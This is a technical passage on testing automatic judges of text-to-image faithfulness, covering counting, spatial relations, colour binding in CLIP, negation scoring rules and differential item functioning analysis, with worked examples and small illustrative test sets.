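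A purpose-built checker helps only if it suits the images. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) combined three detectors to score images for prompts asking for 1 to 100 objects. Using any one of them alone shifted the average score by at least 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. Their scoring rule also ignores detections below 70% confidence when the prompt asks for up to three objects, but lowers that threshold to 30% for ten or more. The same image can therefore get a higher count because the prompt asked for more objects.

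One precaution is to find the count at which a judge becomes unreliable and test only below it. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* did this for its prompts with new objects, keeping a number only if both of its judges could count it reliably. The only number that passed was five, which each judge counted correctly in 47 of 50 images.

### When people disagree about the count

People are not a reliable reference for large counts either. Wadhwa and colleagues had three annotators count the objects in 14,400 images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.82 for requests of 1 to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50 and 0.33 for 76 to 100. The correlation between the detectors and people was above 0.80 up to 50 objects but only about 0.40 for 76 to 100. Some of the ambiguity in the images was deliberate, since half the benchmark's prompts add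 words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped".

Measured agreement on counts also depends on the statistic. Fleiss' kappa normally treats 87 and 88 as a full disagreement. *D2D* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.924 for people counting objects in generated images, using a version that treats close numbers as near agreement. That version is suitable for measuring the size of counting errors but too lenient for a pass/fail verdict, where one extra object changes the answer.

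When people disagree about small counts, they mostly disagree about what to count. In a sample of 280 images from the study by Li and colleagues, two annotators agreed 94.3% of the time on whether an image was countable. When both thought it was, they gave the same number 98.4% of the time. For traffic lights, the generator FLUX.2-dev often drew poles with several signal heads, and under the study's rules such an image had no valid count. Agreement on whether traffic-light images were countable fell to 85.6%, but the annotators always gave the same number when both considered an image countable.

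Judges that could only return a number had no way to reject these images. When its instructions included example images, Qwen3.5-27B's pass rate for FLUX.2-dev's traffic-light images was 74 percentage points higher than people's. Letting it reject images raised its kappa over the whole study from 0.66 to 0.76. Such errors also narrowed the measured gap between generators. People's pass rate was 25.4 points higher for Qwen-Image-2512 than for FLUX.2-dev, but the difference was only 0.4 to 17.9 points across 20 combinations of judge and instructions.

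### Test items for counting

The most useful test keeps the scene fixed and changes the number by one. For the prompt "six apples on a table", a small set could look like this:

| Image | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Six apples, well apart | Pass | The judge cannot count even a clear scene |
| The same scene with five apples | Fail | It accepts an approximate number |
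| The same scene with seven apples | Fail | It accepts extras |
| Six apples, two of them overlapping | Pass | It merges objects that touch |

Repeating the set with three and ten apples shows where the judge stops being reliable. Scoring the first image against the prompts "five apples" and "seven apples" shows whether the number in the prompt affects the answer. A judge that gives all of these nearly the same score is recognising apples without counting them.

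### Left, right and under

GenEval's position rule compares the centres of two detected boxes. Let *x* be the distance of a centre from the left edge of the image and *w* the width of the box. Then

B is right of A if *x*_B > *x*_A + 0.1 × (*w*_A + *w*_B)

The rule for "below" is the same, but uses heights instead of widths and measures distances from the top edge. The margin prevents a verdict when two objects almost coincide, and Ghosh and colleagues chose 0.1 because it agreed best with their annotators. On the full benchmark at the time, GenEval passed only 3 to 13% of position images from the three sources in the human study, so much of its 82.3% agreement was probably agreement that images had failed.

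Box centres work for judging left and right, but not for judging a relation such as "a suitcase under a table". In the following invented example, an evaluator applies the "below" rule to a table whose box runs from 200 to 500 pixels below the top edge of the image.

| Scene | Suitcase box | Distance between centres | Margin required | Rule's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low suitcase under the table | 390–490 | 90 | 40 | Pass | Pass |
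| Tall suitcase under the table | 275–495 | 35 | 52 | Fail | Pass |
| Suitcase in front of the table | 360–580 | 120 | 52 | Pass | Fail |

The tall suitcase fails because its centre is almost level with the table's. The suitcase in front passes because nearer objects on the floor appear lower in the picture. No margin fixes both errors, since the box coordinates do not show which object is nearer.

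Vision-language judges don't depend on such a rule, and recent ones handle flat relations well. Li and colleagues had one annotator label 400 images made from GenEval's position prompts, of which 390 had a definite answer. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 agreed with the annotator on 94.9 to 96.4% of those 390 with each of four sets of instructions. Gemma 4 E4B was right on only 74.6% when asked one question about the whole prompt, hardly better than the 72.3% it would have scored by passing every image. When it first checked that the objects were visible and then checked the relation, its accuracy rose to 91.3%.

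### Depth and the object's own left

Judging relations in depth takes more information than a flat picture gives directly. *Getting Space Right* (2026) states that vision-language models struggle to judge which object is nearer and where one object hides another, and that fixed detector rules fail on complex relations.

Left and right can also depend on which way an object faces. A dog's left is on the viewer's right when the dog faces the viewer, and on the viewer's left when it faces away. A judge that ignores the dog's direction will therefore be wrong about "on the dog's left" when the dog faces the viewer, which is how generators tend to draw things.

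Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GenSpace*, built a specialised pipeline for such cases:

1. A detector finds the objects, and the image scores 0 if one is missing.
2. Other models estimate how far away each object is, which way it faces and how the camera is angled. The pipeline combines these estimates into a three-dimensional layout.
3. Fixed rules compare the layout with the prompt. A relation scores 100 or 0, while a direction gets full marks within 30 degrees of the target and none beyond 45.

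Three annotators labelled 900 generated or edited images as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The table shows how often each judge chose the same label, for three of the nine kinds of spatial demand and for the overall average. Relations without a viewpoint include "side by side" and "back to back".

| Judge | From the camera's view | From the object's view | Without a viewpoint | All nine kinds |
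|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSpace pipeline | 96% | 73% | 56% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 50% | 48% | 56.4% |
| o3 | 92% | 45% | 44% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 42% | 46% | 53.2% |

The drop from the camera's view to the object's view is large for every judge. With 100 images per kind, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the order of the three general models means little. The overall gap between the pipeline and the models may also be exaggerated. The models gave scores from 0 to 100, but Wang, Xu and colleagues counted only 100 as "correct" and only 0 as "incorrect", so a model that gave a faithful image 95 was marked wrong. The pipeline's relation scores are always 0 or 100, so this rule rarely penalized it.

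Newer results look better but come from an easier task. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether judges could pick the preferred image from a pair when the prompt described how several objects were arranged. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 89 to 95% of the time, and SpatialScore, a judge trained for the task, did better still. Random guessing would get half of these pairs right but only about a third of GenSpace's labels. Choosing the better of two images also tests only the ordering condition. The position prompts that Li and colleagues used involve neither depth nor an object's own left, so their high figures do not show that newer judges can handle GenSpace's hardest cases.

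Some apparent errors on spatial prompts are disagreements about how to interpret the wording. If annotators agree once their instructions say whose left is meant, the judge needs the same instruction before anyone counts its answer as an error. If they still disagree, the objects may overlap too much for a clear answer, and those images belong in a separate category. In the 2023 study, GenEval's agreement with people rose from 83% on all images to 91% on the 860 images where all five annotators agreed.

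### Test items for spatial relations

Mirroring an image swaps left and right and leaves almost everything else unchanged. But it swaps both the viewer's left and the dog's left, so a mirrored pair cannot show which one the judge uses. Turning the dog around can show this, because it changes the dog's left but not the viewer's.

| Image | "A ball left of a dog, as seen by the viewer" | "A ball on the dog's own left" |
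|---|---|---|
| Dog faces the viewer, ball on the viewer's left | Pass | Fail |
| The same image mirrored | Fail | Pass |
| Dog faces away, ball on the viewer's left | Pass | Pass |
| The same image mirrored | Fail | Fail |

A judge that always uses the viewer's left gets the first column right but gives the same answers in the second column, where the first two are wrong. The prompt "a ball beside a dog" is a useful control, because its score should not change when the image is mirrored. The scene should contain no writing, which would look wrong in reverse. The three suitcase scenes above can test depth, with the prompts "a suitcase under a table" and "a suitcase in front of a table".

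## Judging attribute binding and negation

Errors on counts and positions often come from crowded or ambiguous images. For attribute binding and negation, the image is usually clear, and errors more often come from how the judge handles the prompt. A judge can detect every object and colour that a prompt mentions but fail to match the colours to the right objects, or fail to account for the prompt saying that one of the objects should be absent.

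### Why swapped colours get nearly the same score

An embedding judge turns the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball" into one vector and "a blue cube and a red ball" into another. *Is CLIP ideal?* models the vector for a scene with two objects as the sum of the vectors for the objects, each shifted a little towards its colour:

red cube and blue ball ≈ (cube + red) + (ball + blue)

blue cube and red ball ≈ (cube + blue) + (ball + red)

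Both sums contain the same four terms, so both scenes have the same vector and the same score. Real CLIP vectors are not identical, but they are often close enough that small incidental details of the image determine which prompt scores higher. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour because the model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, measured attribute binding on a large scale. One of their tests has 28,748 cases, each with part of a photograph, a correct caption such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and the same caption with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. BLIP reached 88%, so the test was not too hard for the models of 2022.

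Researchers who suspected that CLIP's training task did not require word order scrambled the captions in two standard collections of photographs. Most models still matched images and captions almost as well as before. Ross and colleagues later shuffled the words given to four judges, and CLIPScore was the least sensitive to the change.

### The Winoground test

Four experts wrote the 400 examples in *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Each example has two photographs, with captions that differ only in word order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

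| Score | What the judge has to do | Guessing | Crowd workers | CLIP in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Score each image higher with its own caption | 25% | 89.5% | 30.8% |
| Image | Score each caption higher with its own image | 25% | 88.5% | 10.5% |
| Group | Do both | 16.7% | 85.5% | 8.0% |

The image score is the most relevant one for judging generated images, because it holds the prompt fixed and compares pictures. CLIP did worse than chance on it. That can happen when a judge gives the same picture the higher score whichever caption it gets. Thrush and colleagues saw signs of this on photographs from the same series, where most models had a group score of zero.

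Winoground covers more than attributes, since the reordered words include nouns, verbs and prepositions. CLIP's text score varied widely with the kind of swap. It was 80.8% on a group of 26 examples with some of the shortest captions, including pairs like "fire truck" and "truck fire", but 22.8% when the swap changed a relation.

### Where CLIP loses the pairing

These failures may occur because CLIP's encoders never record which colour goes with which object, or because they record it in a form that the comparison between text and image ignores. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (ICLR 2026), Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) separated these explanations using computer-drawn scenes with two objects. For each object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the object's attribute from the finished vector alone. They then tested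 the probes on scenes with pairings of object and attribute that were absent from their training data.

| Scenes | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | CLIP choosing between the correct and the swapped caption | The same choice after a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

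Guessing would score 12 to 25% on the probes and 50% on the captions. The pairing is therefore present in both vectors, and CLIP loses it when it compares them. The two encoders seem to record the pairing differently, since the cosine between the image and text probes' weights was only 0.09 to 0.20. Multiplying every text vector by a single learned matrix, the correction in the last column, raised the cosine to between 0.65 and 0.78 without changing CLIP itself.

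The evidence is stronger for images than for text. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to detect which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes still reached 85% on these encoders' text vectors, but only 66% on their image vectors. The correction helped less with real photographs, raising CLIP's accuracy from 63% to 69% on the attribute test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

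*Is CLIP ideal?* makes a stronger claim, that no space of this kind can represent the basic content of images together with attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. Its proof for binding relies on the sums above, which it derives by requiring the vector for two objects to be as close as possible to both and as far as possible from all others. But to rank captions correctly, the vector only has to be closer to the right objects than to the wrong ones, which leaves room to record the pairing. The probe results support this, since no probe could recover a pairing from identical vectors.

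*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) shows that dual encoders can represent binding in theory, because suitable vectors exist. In the 18 released models it measured, captions with swapped attributes were only about 25 to 35% as far apart as its theory allows, so the geometry was not what limited these models. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that similar models, trained from scratch on synthetic scenes, learned binding that carried over to unseen objects once the training data covered enough combinations. An embedding judge that checks binding is therefore possible, but it is safer to assume that a released CLIP model doesn't check it until a test shows otherwise.

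### Binding in question-based judges

Judges built on recent vision-language models can do far better, depending on the backbone. In the comparison by Ramos and colleagues, VQAScore had a group score of 75.5% on Winoground with Qwen3.5-27B, 31.0% with InternVL3.5-4B, and 19.8% with Gemma-4-12B, the last of which is close to guessing. Winoground has been public since 2022, so some of these backbones may have trained on it, and a new set of swapped prompts would be a safer check.

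On Winoground, letting the model reason before it answers raised VQAScore to 78.2% and DEPICT from 74.5% to 80.0%. But reasoning also pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1. This produced ties between images, and the correlation with human ratings fell on a subset of GenAI-Bench.

Splitting the prompt into questions can discard the pairing before the backbone receives the image. Suppose the question writer turns "a red cube and a blue ball" into these four questions:

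- Is there a cube?
- Is there a ball?
- Is anything red?
- Is anything blue?

Suppose a judge checks the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball" by asking separately whether the image contains a cube, a ball, something red and something blue. An image of a blue cube and a red ball would pass all four questions. Asking "Is the cube red?" and "Is the ball blue?" would catch the swap. DSG is meant to ask such questions, but for 12.9% of Winoground's caption pairs, it generated identical questions for both captions.

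In many of the remaining pairs, the two captions had questions in common. With DSG's method, the captions in a pair shared 44% of their distinct questions on average, compared with 27% when the model wrote questions directly from the captions. The typical gap between the two captions' scores shrank from 0.198 to 0.118. Switching to DSG's method lowered the group score of DEPICT's question-based part from 65.8% to 44.8%, with everything else in that part unchanged.

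Even well-written questions can produce scores that are too high in two cases. The first is swapped attributes. If the questions cover the cube, the ball and the colour of each, a picture with both colours swapped gets two of four answers right and scores 0.50, although a person might consider the attributes entirely wrong. The second is extra objects. For "a brown dog and a black cat", the question "Is there a brown dog?" gets a correct "yes" even if a black dog stands next to the brown one. If the labelling rules fail such an image, the judge also needs a question about whether there is exactly one dog.

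### The fixed-YES assumption

A decomposed judge might split the prompt "a kitchen with no people" into two questions, "Is this a kitchen?" and "Are there people?". For a faithful image, the correct answers are "yes" and "no". DSG and Soft-TIFA, as Ramos and colleagues ran them, count "yes" as the right answer to both, which their paper calls the fixed-YES assumption. A kitchen with no people therefore loses marks, and a kitchen with a cook gets full marks.

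The error violates even the ordering condition, because the unfaithful image scores higher than the faithful one. It is also an example of crossing DIF, a bias whose direction depends on how faithful the image is.

A judge can ask "Is the kitchen free of people?", so that "yes" is the correct answer, but its backbone then has to interpret a negated question. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on such questions and found significant weaknesses, with accuracy first falling and then rising as models got larger. Rewording also requires an extracted statement to reword, and DSG's extraction method, run on a current backbone, returned none for 47% of the purely negative captions in one test.

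The flaw is easy to overlook because ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger it. Ramos and colleagues estimated that the correct answer was "no" for only 3.0% of their generated questions on GenAI-Bench and 0.1% on TIFA's own benchmark of 160 prompts. A judge with this flaw can therefore correlate well with human ratings on either benchmark and still fail on a user's negation prompts.

### Scoring by agreement

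DEPICT avoids the assumption by comparing the answers from the image with those from the prompt alone. Write *v* for the probability of "yes" from the image and *t* for the probability of "yes" from the prompt. Ramos and colleagues compare three rules for scoring a question:

Faith = *v*

Confirm = *v* × *t*

Agree = *v* × *t* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *t*)

Faith is the rule that Soft-TIFA uses when every expected answer is "yes". Agree is the probability that the two answers match, whether both are "yes" or both are "no". The formula here treats "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers, while DEPICT uses the probability that the backbone assigns to "no".

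For the question "Are there people?" and an image of an empty kitchen, the backbone assigns "yes" a probability of 0.05 from the image and 0.03 from the prompt.

- Faith gives 0.05.
- Confirm gives 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015.
- Agree gives 0.0015 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92.

The next table averages the scores for this question and "Is this a kitchen?" for three images. The invented probabilities are 0.95 for things that are in the image, 0.05 for things that are not, and 0.98 for "yes" to the kitchen question from the prompt.

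| Image | Faithful? | Faith | Confirm | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen | Yes | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen with a cook | No | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Empty garden | No | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Faith scores the kitchen with the cook much higher than the one without. Confirm rewards neither the cook's presence nor the correct absence, so the two kitchens score almost the same. Only Agree ranks the faithful image, the kitchen without the cook, first.

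DEPICT also weights each question by the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the prompt. The question about people gets a weight of 0.94, while a question that the prompt leaves open, with *t* near 0.5, gets almost none. The weights made little difference in practice, because the prompts settled nearly all the questions.

### Results on NegBench

NegBench is the main test of negation for models that match text and images. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built it from about 79,000 examples using photographs, videos and medical scans. One task is to find images for queries such as "a beach with no people". The other is the four-option caption choice, where guessing gets 25%. The correct caption follows one of three patterns:

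- affirmative, as in "This image includes a table"
- negation, as in "This image does not include a dog"
- hybrid, as in "This image includes a table but not a dog".

The wrong captions claim that something absent is present or deny something that is visible.

On one set of photographs, CLIP correctly answered 82% of the questions with an affirmative answer and 3% of those with a negated one. The second score is far below what guessing would give, which points to a systematic error. If a photograph shows a dog but no cat, the caption "does not include a dog" is false but mentions something in the picture, so it matches the image better than the true caption "does not include a cat". Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP-like models often give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. Larger versions of CLIP did no better. For the same reason, CLIPScore is likely to score a crowded kitchen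 higher than an empty one when the prompt says "no people".

Ramos and colleagues ran question-based judges on 5,914 of the multiple-choice questions, using Qwen3.5-27B as the backbone. "Agree alone" is DEPICT without its whole-prompt score.

| Judge | All questions | Affirmative | Negation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA | 19.1% | 48.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| DSG | 34.7% | 73.1% | 10.7% | 18.1% |
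| VQAScore | 84.7% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| Agree alone | 88.3% | 91.2% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| DEPICT | 86.9% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 84.3% |

Soft-TIFA and Agree differ here only in the scoring rule. Confirm came between them at 66.4%. Soft-TIFA also did poorly on affirmative captions, probably because "with a table" and "with no table" lead to the same question about a table, so the rule gives both captions the same score.

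The comparison is somewhat unfair to Soft-TIFA. Ramos and colleagues applied its rule to DEPICT's questions, and their instructions to the question writer required positive wording. That wording makes "no" the correct answer for most negated captions. Someone who writes prompts from templates already knows which answers should be "no" and could remove the flaw by recording them as the expected answers, without a second round of questions.

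VQAScore largely avoids the problem because its single question contains the whole caption, including any "no" or "without". How well it handles these words still depends on the backbone model.

| Backbone | VQAScore, affirmative | VQAScore, negation | Agree alone, affirmative | Agree alone, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.5% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.2% | 49.9% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
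| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 89.1% |

VQAScore was 18 points worse on negation with Qwen3-VL-4B and 8 points better with Gemma-4-31B, so a claim that it "handles negation" applies only to the backbone tested.

NegBench's task is also easier than judging generated images. Its captions are short and mostly formulaic, and the judge only has to choose between captions for one photograph. On GenAI-Bench, which uses generated images, VQAScore agreed less with people on negation than on attributes.

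### What agreement scoring leaves unsolved

Comparing the two answers corrects errors about what should be in the image, but not errors about what is there. Ramos and colleagues describe a photograph whose correct caption was "A bottle is not shown". The backbone correctly inferred from the caption that there should be no bottle, but it gave a probability of about 0.7 that the image contained one. DEPICT scored the correct caption 0.22 and the false caption "This image features a bottle" 0.53. The whole-prompt part of the score did not correct the error, because it came from the same backbone and made the same mistake.

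Answers from the caption seem to cause fewer errors. Ramos and colleagues checked these answers for most of the negated captions in NegBench, and 97.6% were right.

A harder problem arises when one false expectation affects both answers. Suppose the prompt is "a child's birthday party" and the question writer adds "Is there a cake?". Because parties usually have cakes, the backbone may answer "yes" both from the prompt and from the image, even though the image shows a bare table. The answers agree, so the image gains marks for a cake that appears in neither the prompt nor the image. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different backbone for each answer, which would mean running two models.

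Judging negation is simpler when the evaluator already knows what the image should leave out. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* stores the excluded concept separately from the prompt, so its judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, only has to check whether that concept is absent and doesn't have to work out from a sentence what the user wanted to exclude. This judge agreed with people on 91% of images, though that figure may hide missed objects.

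The test concepts were things that generators tend to add without being asked, such as a bathtub when the prompt is "a bathroom". They are also good for testing a judge, because a backbone that relies on expectation is most likely to report a bathtub where there is none.

The absence question is not enough by itself, since a picture of an empty field also has no bathtub. The study separately scored how well images matched the rest of the prompt, and those scores had a correlation of at least 0.71 with human ratings. An evaluator would count an image as faithful only if it passed both checks.

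### Test items for binding and negation

Six images are enough for a first check of a judge.

| Prompt | Image | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A red cube and a blue ball" | Red cube, blue ball | Pass | The judge misses a plain match |
| | Blue cube, red ball | Fail | It ignores which colour belongs to which object |
| | Red cube, red ball | Fail | It doesn't notice that a colour is missing |
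| "A kitchen with no people" | Empty kitchen | Pass | It counts a correct absence as an error |
| | Kitchen with a cook | Fail | It ignores the word "no" |
| | Empty garden | Fail | It rewards the absence and ignores the rest |

A judge that rejects an image of two red objects but accepts one with the colours swapped is treating the prompt as a list of words. For negation, the prompt "a kitchen" is a useful control. The empty kitchen and the one with the cook should score about the same on it, so a large gap means that one picture scores higher for reasons unrelated to the word "no". If the prompt is changed to "a kitchen with people", the kitchen with the cook should score higher.

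The same images can show whether a decomposed judge fails because of its questions or its backbone, since the evaluator can read each question and its answer. Correct answers with a wrong total point to the questions or the scoring rule, which a better backbone would not fix. A wrong answer, such as detecting a person in the empty kitchen, is a backbone error that will remain even if the scoring rule changes.

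## Testing a judge for differential item functioning

A few well-chosen test images can expose a fault in a judge, but they don't show how much the fault changes scores across a whole prompt type. The test for differential item functioning (DIF), a method from educational testing, measures this.

### Equally able test-takers

Suppose a mathematics test has a question about cricket scores, and pupils in India answer it correctly more often than pupils in Brazil. The question may be unfair, or the Indian pupils may be better at mathematics. To separate these explanations, we can compare pupils from both countries who have the same ability, usually measured by total score. If the Indian pupils still do better on this question, answering it correctly probably depends partly on knowing cricket.

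*DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from "impact", an overall difference between groups that may reflect real differences in ability. In the opening example, the weak generator in Case A produces impact and the biased judge in Case B produces DIF.

A large impact can exist without any detectable DIF. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) treated 81 language models as test-takers and 398 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark as questions. A model passes a question by refusing the request. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, but when they compared models with similar overall refusal scores, they flagged no request as favouring either group.

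The reverse also happens. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) analyses a health survey of 180,553 children aged 11 or 15. Among children with an average overall level of complaints, nearly 83% of the 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping, compared with 70% of the 11-year-olds. Older children therefore score higher on the sleep question than their other complaints would predict.

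### From test-takers to images

The method carries over to judges once each part has a counterpart.

| Educational testing | Testing a judge |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | Prompt-image pair |
| Right or wrong answer to one question | Judge's pass or fail |
| Ability | Faithfulness |
| Total test score, used for matching | Human labels, used for matching |
| Group, such as country | Prompt type |

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) checks whether a judge passes equally faithful images equally often for every prompt type. No one appears to have published a DIF test of a judge that scores images against prompts, so the procedure described here comes from educational testing and from studies of judges that score text.

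An evaluator first picks a reference type, such as colour prompts, and compares each other type with it. The choice affects only how to read the results, since swapping the reference from colours to counting would turn leniency on counting into equal strictness on colours. The evaluator then sorts the images into levels of faithfulness, using the same rule for every type. For example, cut-offs at 2.5 and 3.5 could divide ratings from 1 to 5 into three levels. Two levels, faithful and unfaithful, are safer if partial faithfulness has no agreed meaning across types.

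The method can also be used for groups other than prompt types. For example, comparing short prompts with long ones at equal faithfulness would show whether a judge penalises length. The method tests only groups named in advance, though tree and clustering methods can search for others.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied an existing method for combining two-by-two tables to test questions. At each level of faithfulness *k*, the evaluator counts four kinds of image:

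| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference type | *A*ₖ | *B*ₖ |
| Type under test | *C*ₖ | *D*ₖ |

With *N*ₖ images at level *k*, the combined odds ratio is

*α* = Σₖ (*A*ₖ*D*ₖ / *N*ₖ) ÷ Σₖ (*B*ₖ*C*ₖ / *N*ₖ)

An *α* of 1 means the method finds no difference. Above 1, the judge favours the reference type, and below 1, it favours the type under test.

Suppose a judge is lenient on counting. The invented data below have 100 colour images and 100 counting images at each level.

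| Faithfulness | Colour images passed | Counting images passed | *AD* / *N* | *BC* / *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 25 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| Middle | 50 | 75 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| High | 90 | 96 | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Sum | | | 11.80 | 34.80 |

The odds ratio is 11.80 / 34.80 = 0.34. At equal faithfulness, the odds that a colour image passes are about a third of the odds for a counting image. The gap in pass rates varies from 6 to 25 percentage points across faithfulness levels, but the odds ratio stays between 0.33 and 0.38.

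The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which publishes the TOEFL English test, converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(*α*)

Here delta is −2.35 × ln(0.34) = 2.5. A positive delta means the judge favours the type under test. ETS sorts deltas into three classes by absolute value. The last column shows what each class means when the judge passes half the reference images.

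| Size of delta | Class | Pass rate for the type under test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, negligible | Between 39% and 61% |
| 1 to 1.5 | B, moderate | 35–39% or 61–65% |
| 1.5 or more | C, large | 35% or lower, or 65% or higher |

A delta of 2.5 is well inside the large class. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.6, assuming the 600 images are independent. If several images share a prompt, the interval is wider, and the evaluator can estimate it by resampling whole prompts.

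An evaluator should act on a difference only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Cichrová and colleagues showed why by simulating tests in which 5 or 10% of the questions had DIF. With samples of 200 or fewer, significance tests flagged about 5% of the unbiased questions, and most of these false positives appeared to have large effects. With samples of 10,000, significance tests flagged 36% of the unbiased questions in one strongly contaminated condition, but the effect sizes were all negligible.

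### A bias that cancels out

Now suppose that a judge inverts negation prompts, an extreme form of the fault that made Soft-TIFA do worse than guessing on NegBench. Colour prompts are again the reference.

| Faithfulness | Colour images passed | Negation images passed | *AD* / *N* | *BC* / *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
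| Sum | | | 53.5 | 53.5 |

The odds ratio is 1 and delta is 0, although the judge passes 90% of the worst negation images and 10% of the best, because the bias in favour of unfaithful images cancels the bias against faithful ones. If the sample had three times as many images at the high level as at the low level, delta would be −2.1 and the judge would look strict on negation. With the reverse ratio, delta would be 2.1 and the judge would look lenient. Neither result would show that the bias changes direction between the two levels.

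The lenient judge shows uniform DIF, because it favours counting at every level of faithfulness. The inverted judge shows crossing DIF, because the direction of its bias changes between levels. Logistic regression can detect both:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*fG*

Here *p* is the probability that the judge passes the image and *f* is the image's faithfulness, coded −1, 0 or 1 for the three levels. *G* is 0 for the reference type and 1 for the type under test. The group term, *β*₂, is the difference between the types at the middle level. The interaction term, *β*₃, is how much that difference changes with each one-level increase in faithfulness.

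| Judge | *β*₁ | *β*₂ | *β*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient on counting | 2.20 | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Inverted on negation | 2.20 | 0 | −4.39 |

For the lenient judge, the interaction is almost zero, and multiplying the group term by 2.35 gives 2.5, the same as the ETS delta. For the inverted judge, the fault shows up entirely in the interaction. The log odds of a pass rise by 2.20 with each level of faithfulness on colours and fall by the same amount on negation (2.20 − 4.39 = −2.19). A regression without the interaction would predict a 50% pass rate in all six groups of images.

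To test for DIF, the evaluator fits the regression with and without the extra terms and checks whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Testing the interaction first makes sense because the group term alone means little if the difference between groups changes direction across levels. Plotting the pass rates at each level makes such a reversal easy to see.

Subtler crossing DIF is easy to miss. Cichrová and colleagues simulated samples from 100 to 10,000 with DIF of various sizes, and logistic regression missed 47% of the questions with crossing DIF, compared with 24% of those with uniform DIF. They advise against interpreting the size of crossing DIF in samples below 500.

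They also found that older cut-offs for a common measure of its size, the increase in Nagelkerke's *R*², were far too high and classified only 9% of the crossing cases correctly. Their proposed cut-offs, 0.002 for "moderate" and 0.008 for "large", raised this to 42%. The inverted judge's value of 0.52 is above all of these cut-offs, but a judge that inverts only some negation prompts could fall below the older ones.

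### Scores that are not pass or fail

Most faithfulness judges return a score, and converting it into a pass/fail verdict can hide or exaggerate DIF. The judge from Case B gives faithful colour images 0.90 but faithful counting images only 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.7, it fails every counting image, including the faithful ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it passes all faithful images of both types and shows no DIF.

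Linear regression can use the scores directly:

score = *a* + *b* · *f* + *c* · *G* + *d* · *fG*

With *f* running from 0 to 1, *c* is the difference between the types' scores for wholly unfaithful images, and *d* is the difference in how fast their scores rise with *f*. We can therefore test two of the conditions for comparable scores directly. Equal rates require *d* to be zero, and equal scores require both *c* and *d* to be zero. For the judge in Case B, *c* is 0 and *d* is −0.30.

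A simpler summary is the standardized mean difference. It is the average of the score gaps between the two types at each level, weighted by the number of images from the type under test at that level. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluates this measure, among others, for questions with more than two possible scores. In Case B, faithful counting images make up 80% of the counting sample and score 0.30 lower than faithful colour images, while unfaithful images of both types score the same. The standardized mean difference is therefore 0.8 × (−0.30) = −0.24, which is the whole gap between the judge's averages of 0.74 for colour and 0.50 for counting. Case A has the same averages, but its standardized mean difference is zero.

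Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, as they can in the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, so the evaluator should also report the gap at each level. Straight lines also fit poorly when scores bunch near 1. The evaluator can instead group the scores into a few ordered categories. *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items* (Thayer and Zwick, 1994) describes an extension of the Mantel-Haenszel test for such data.

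### How wrong labels create false DIF

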